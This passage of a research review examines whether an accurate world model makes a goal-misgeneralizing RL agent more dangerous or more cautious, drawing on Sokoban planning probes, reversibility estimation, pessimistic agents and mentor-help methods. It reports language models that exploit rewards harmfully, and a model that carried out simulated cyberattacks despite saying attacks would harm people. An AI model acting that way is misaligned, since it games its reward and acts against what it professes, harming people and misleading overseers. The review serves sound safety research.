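Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a similar warning that making an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse. A map is one of those abilities, so the argument should apply to it too, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by varying the fidelity of an agent's map while keeping its wrong goal the same.

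The closest experiments vary capability more generally. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent scored far worse than a random policy when it followed the misleading partner, so its ability to navigate made its mistake worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares agents of different ability trained on a flawed reward. Larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. More precise actions and, eventually, longer training also lowered the true reward. Better observations, which are the closest of these to a better map, lowered it only slightly. However, these agents were doing what they were rewarded for, so their failure was not goal misgeneralization.

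Greater ability can also reduce the effects of a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues compared their ordinary CoinRun agent with a simple program that always moved right. The program ran into the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent collected it in 59.1%. The researchers think the trained agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava. If so, its extra skill served the intended goal by accident, because the coin was often on the way to the end of the level. Whether a better map does harm therefore depends on what lies on the way to the wrong goal and what is there when the agent arrives.

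Results from language models are mixed as well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models in three settings that rewarded harmful behaviour. Larger models exploited the reward harmfully more often in two of the settings (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 between size and harm) and less often in the third, a simulated therapy conversation (−0.84). *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' failures become less consistent the longer they reason and act, and that in several settings larger models fail less consistently than smaller ones. An agent that fails erratically is less likely to use a good map to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

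*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a flawed reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about the true one. It also proves that some flawed rewards produce better results than the status quo if the agent's abilities are limited enough, so theory doesn't imply that every gain in ability makes things worse. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case of goal misgeneralization is nearly severe enough to cause catastrophe, and that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. But being able to explain a mistake doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, as Arghal and colleagues' agent showed by collecting useless keys.

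Researchers could test the claim about maps directly. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 100 maze agents that differed only in their random seed, and compares their preferences with their capabilities. A similar study could measure how faithful each agent's map is, select agents with the same wrong goal, and place something harmful where they head. Editing connections in a single agent's map would be a stricter test, because the agent's goal would be more likely to stay the same.

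## Whether a faithful map predicts caution

An agent that pursues the wrong goal does less harm if it stops before a step it cannot undo. To do this in unfamiliar conditions, it needs a record of which moves are irreversible, a sign that its situation is unfamiliar, and a tendency to hold back from irreversible moves in unfamiliar situations. A faithful map supplies only the record of irreversible moves.

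### What caution requires

A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is irreversible if no route in the state graph leads from $s'$ back to $s$. An agent with an accurate map could check this for any move. However, the theorems about capable agents don't guarantee that the map is accurate here, because they exclude states with no way back and only loosely bound the map's error on rare events.

To be cautious, an agent needs to know more than which moves are irreversible, because many useful moves are irreversible. A kitchen robot that refused all of them could never crack an egg. It needs to separate irreversible moves whose results are well established from those whose results are uncertain. A map doesn't show this difference, because an arrow looks the same whether the agent has followed it a thousand times or inferred it from one similar case. How the agent responds to uncertainty also depends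 on its training or design, not on the map.

Suppose that in training, the coin in the ring-shaped corridor is sometimes at the bottom of the pit. Fetching it ends the task, so the agent learns to drop in at cell 4 even though no move leads out. After training, the pit floods, and the water would ruin the agent. A cautious agent would stay on the ring and signal for help. The table shows what happens if one requirement is missing:

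| Records the drop as one-way | Detects that the water is new | Holds back from irreversible moves in new conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Steps in, because its map shows a way out |
| Yes | No | Yes | Steps in, as it did in training |
| Yes | Yes | No | Steps in to fetch the coin |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays on the ring and signals for help |

Three of these four agents can have perfect maps, and two of those three still fall in. An agent that halts at anything unusual needs no map, but it would also stop for harmless changes such as a repainted wall. A good map makes caution more selective by letting the agent continue in unusual conditions as long as it can retrace its steps.

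*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently carried out cyberattacks in simulated tests, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is only an analogy for an agent that recognizes a danger but lacks the disposition to hold back, because the researchers did not probe the model for a map.

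### Planning around one-way moves in Sokoban

The closest experimental evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. To reverse a push, the player has to reach the far side of the box, which is often blocked by a wall. If a box gets stuck in a corner that isn't a target, the level usually becomes unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes in an 8-by-8 playing area. The reward was −0.1 for each step, +1 for each box on a target, and +10 for finishing the level. The network had no built-in model of the game.

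The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the network's activity so that the probe predicted a different direction, the agent pushed the box that way in 49% of cases.

The edits seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to an obvious deadlock, such as a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a deadlock, the success rate rose to 82.5%. This suggests that the network has some information about pushes it cannot undo, and that this information can override an edited plan. But the researchers edited only the current square, and they suggest that the failures may be explained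 by a conflict with the original plan, which remained in the activity for the other squares.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested edits to planned routes over whole episodes, in levels built to offer a short route and a long one. Editing the agent's own planned route made it solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Editing a box's planned route succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts. Similar edits along random directions succeeded in 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's route. The study also gives examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which never happened in training.

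Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the 2024 network builds its plans. Some channels of its activity each stand for a direction, and high activity at a square means a box or the agent will move that way from there. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so another path can take over. When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 58 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by about 11 points.

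Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, since they encode where each move leads and block moves into walls. But pushing a box into a corner is a possible move. The network may avoid it only because no path from the corner reaches a target, without representing that the push is irreversible. If so, irreversibility alone would not lead it to avoid a push that lay on a path to a target, however unfamiliar the level.

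### Is the delay caution or better planning?

The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

Several results support them. Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level. The network's plans had an accuracy score (F1) of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 otherwise. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand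 still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced much of the pacing.

Extra time also prevents mistakes. Giving the agent six waiting steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels that it solved only with this extra time, it had otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early, completing an easy part of the puzzle in a way that could block the rest.

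Pacing before an irreversible move is sensible, but training is enough to explain it. Six steps of pacing reduce the reward by 0.6, and finishing a level earns 10. Ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes, pacing therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The agent also paces in levels of the kind it trained on. The delay depends on how good its plan is, and there is no evidence that it depends on how unfamiliar the level is, so it reflects better planning rather than caution. The agent also paces until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, when pacing serves no purpose.

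A network can need more time because a puzzle is hard or because something about it is new. To separate these causes, researchers could compare familiar levels with levels that contain unfamiliar objects or layouts but need equally long solutions. If the agent delayed longer in the unfamiliar levels, mainly before irreversible pushes, that would be much stronger evidence of caution.

The network's performance on larger levels shows what happens when it leaves familiar conditions. Its final stage accepts only one level size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the next move from the earlier layers. Without retraining those layers, the network solved levels three to four times larger in area and number of boxes than those in training:

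| Test levels | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however long the researchers let it compute. The later study got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which made long paths more stable.

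These tests measure competence. A cautious agent that could not solve a large level would stop before getting a box permanently stuck, and the researchers don't report whether the network did this. The game also gives the agent no way to ask for help. No published study appears to have measured the map fidelity of many agents and tested whether those with better maps were more cautious.

### Learning which moves cannot be undone

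An agent can learn which moves are irreversible without learning a full map. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced for doing this from experience alone. It records how often one state comes before another. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the score is

$$\psi(s', s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \text{ after } s]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \text{ after } s] + \mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } s' \text{ before } s]}$$

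where the counts are of pairs of visits, in practice those that occur within a limited number of steps of each other. If the corridor agent wanders round the ring for a long time, it visits cell 4 before cell 3 about as often as after it, so the score for that move is close to 0.5. It visits the pit only after cell 4, so the score for the drop is 1. For an action with several possible results, the method averages the scores.

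The score depends on the agent's habits, as the successor representation does. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise and the method compares only visits at most four steps apart. Cell 4 then always follows cell 3, so the step looks irreversible even though the agent could turn round. This error would only make the agent too careful. A more serious problem is that an agent that has never entered the pit has no data about it, so it must estimate the drop's reversibility from similar moves elsewhere.

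*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to predict whether states are reversible, using labels that the agent requests. It then uses these predictions to decide when the agent needs outside intervention. The test environments include a maze with trenches that the agent cannot escape, a task with a mug that the agent must not drop outside a boundary, and a task with a peg that can fall off a table. The study compares this approach with the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, which needs no labels, after adding a similar intervention rule to their method.

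Both methods need accurate information about irreversible moves but not about the rest of the state graph. The corridor agent's map could be missing several arrows on the ring, and the agent could still avoid the pit. Neither method requires the agent to estimate how much it doesn't know, so in unfamiliar conditions it depends on its predictions of reversibility remaining correct.

### Caution with a perfect map and an uncertain reward

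An early experiment produced different levels of caution in agents that had the same map. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained 2,000 neural networks, each from a different random start, to predict the reward in familiar situations. They estimated an agent's ignorance from how much the networks' predictions differed. The predictions are generally similar in familiar situations because the networks learned from the same data, but they may differ in new ones.

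The agent then must choose a policy that does well even if the less favourable predictions are right. At each training stage, the method draws $N$ of the networks, finds the $k$ that give the current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy under those $k$. Making $k$ smaller relative to $N$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

In the first task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 for naming the right one. It could also ask for help, which always earned 0.25. Suppose the agent sees a picture of a boot, and 12 of 20 networks predict a reward of 1 for answering "3" while the other eight predict 0. The average is 0.6, which is more than 0.25, so an ordinary agent answers "3". A pessimistic agent uses the lowest prediction, 0, and asks for help.

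The researchers tested the agents on clothing and letters without further reward. When each policy handled a single image, the most pessimistic agent, with $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only 2% of ordinary digits. Agents that trusted one network asked for help on at most about 2% of the new images. When the researchers optimized one policy for all the new images together, the most pessimistic agent asked for help on only 29% of clothing images and 6% of letters.

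The agent also needed enough experience to become cautious. When the networks learned from only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, making the agent more pessimistic did not lead it to ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably gave a reward of 0.25.

The second kind of task is more relevant to maps. An agent drove on a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points for driving in a ditch or hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during the test. The pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while agents that relied on a single reward prediction almost always drove at full speed.

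All these agents had the correct transition probabilities for the new road, so their maps were all perfect. Their caution differed because they handled uncertainty about the reward differently. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a faithful map is not sufficient for caution, although the researchers supplied the maps and the environment was very small.

The method therefore needs an accurate map and an estimate of the agent's uncertainty, but it estimates only uncertainty about the reward. It could help an agent that knew the pit had no exit and was unsure how bad it was to be there, but not an agent that was unsure whether there was an exit. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave uncertainty about transitions to future work and point out that it makes robust policies much harder to compute.

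### Asking a mentor instead of learning the map

An agent can also be cautious by avoiding any action that nobody has shown to be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can learn this way even if some errors are permanent.

They begin with a problem that no agent can solve alone. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot find out which is which without risking permanent failure. In their setting, the agent can get the information it needs by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state.

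At each step, the agent computes the action that an ordinary learning algorithm would choose. If the mentor has already demonstrated that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learning algorithm can improve.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. An agent that falls into the pit early while the mentor stays out loses reward on every later step. Under some other definitions, regret depends only on how well the agent acts in the states it reaches, so an agent in the pit would count as successful because no action there is better than any other.

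Over $T$ steps, with states that the agent describes by $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret and the rate of questions both approach zero. But the question rate falls very slowly if $n$ is large. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives a question rate over a million steps of about 3% for $n = 1$ and 53% for $n = 10$.

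The agent needs an estimate of its ignorance rather than a map. This estimate is the distance between the current state and the states in which the mentor has helped. In the corridor, the agent could copy the mentor round the ring and never step inwards at cell 4. It would stay safe even though its experience contained no information about the pit.

The proof assumes that the agent computes this distance perfectly, and that what the mentor does in one state has similar effects in similar states:

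$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s)) - P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s')) \rVert_{\text{TV}} \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, $L$ is a constant, and the left side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. Suppose again that cell 2 has a gap leading to a harmless alcove. The mentor steps inwards there, but walks past the pit at cell 4. If the agent treated cells 2 and 4 as nearly identical, it might copy the inward step at cell 4. The assumption rules this out because the two actions have completely different results at cell 4, so the left side is 1 and the cells must be at least $1/L$ apart.

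A suitable similarity measure must therefore separate places with different hazards, which is part of what a map would record. Plaut and colleagues liken perfect distances to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, sufficiently simple class. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

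### When to trust a predictive model

If an agent does have a map, it can still check whether the map is reliable enough for the decision at hand. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, develop a rule for this. The agent has a reference behaviour, and a learned model of the environment predicts that a different behaviour would be better. The agent switches only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

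where $S$ is the estimated advantage of switching according to the model, $B$ bounds the effect of the model's errors on that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for error in computing the estimate.

Suppose the corridor agent's model predicts that stepping inwards to reach a coin is worth 5 more than staying on the ring. If $B$ is 8 and $\xi$ is 1, subtracting both from 5 gives −4, so the agent stays on the ring and gathers evidence about the model. If that evidence confirms the prediction and lowers $B$ to 3, the result is 1 and the agent steps in.

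Zhu and colleagues prove that high accuracy alone cannot justify such a decision. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, while a very large error can leave the value of every policy unchanged. They also prove that watching an agent fail, even over any number of episodes, may not show whether the fault was in its model or in how it makes decisions. The model may be wrong only about an action the agent has never tried, as it could be for an agent that has always walked round the ring.

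The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments with 16 states and four actions. Over 11,520 proposed decisions, the rule reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. They also tested language models on three sets of tool-use tasks, in which a separate predictive model proposed changes to their actions. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 63% of tasks on average without the predictive model, 51% when it always accepted the changes, and 92% with the rule. These tests measured task success rather than irreversible harm.

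The rule requires the agent to estimate how much it doesn't know about the map, but the map itself doesn't have to be accurate. A better map would let the agent act more often, because a smaller $B$ allows it to accept smaller advantages. Close choices require more evidence, since halving the advantage requires about four times as many samples.

The rule is limited as a form of caution in two ways. First, it guarantees only that the agent does no worse on average than its reference behaviour, which may itself be unsafe. Second, one way of setting $B$ assumes that new decisions resemble those used to calibrate it, which may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Another way is to sample every action in every state many times and use the results to bound the model's error. Zhu and colleagues could do this in their simulated environments, but in the corridor the agent would have to drop into the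 pit repeatedly, which is possible only if someone can lift it out or test it in a simulator.
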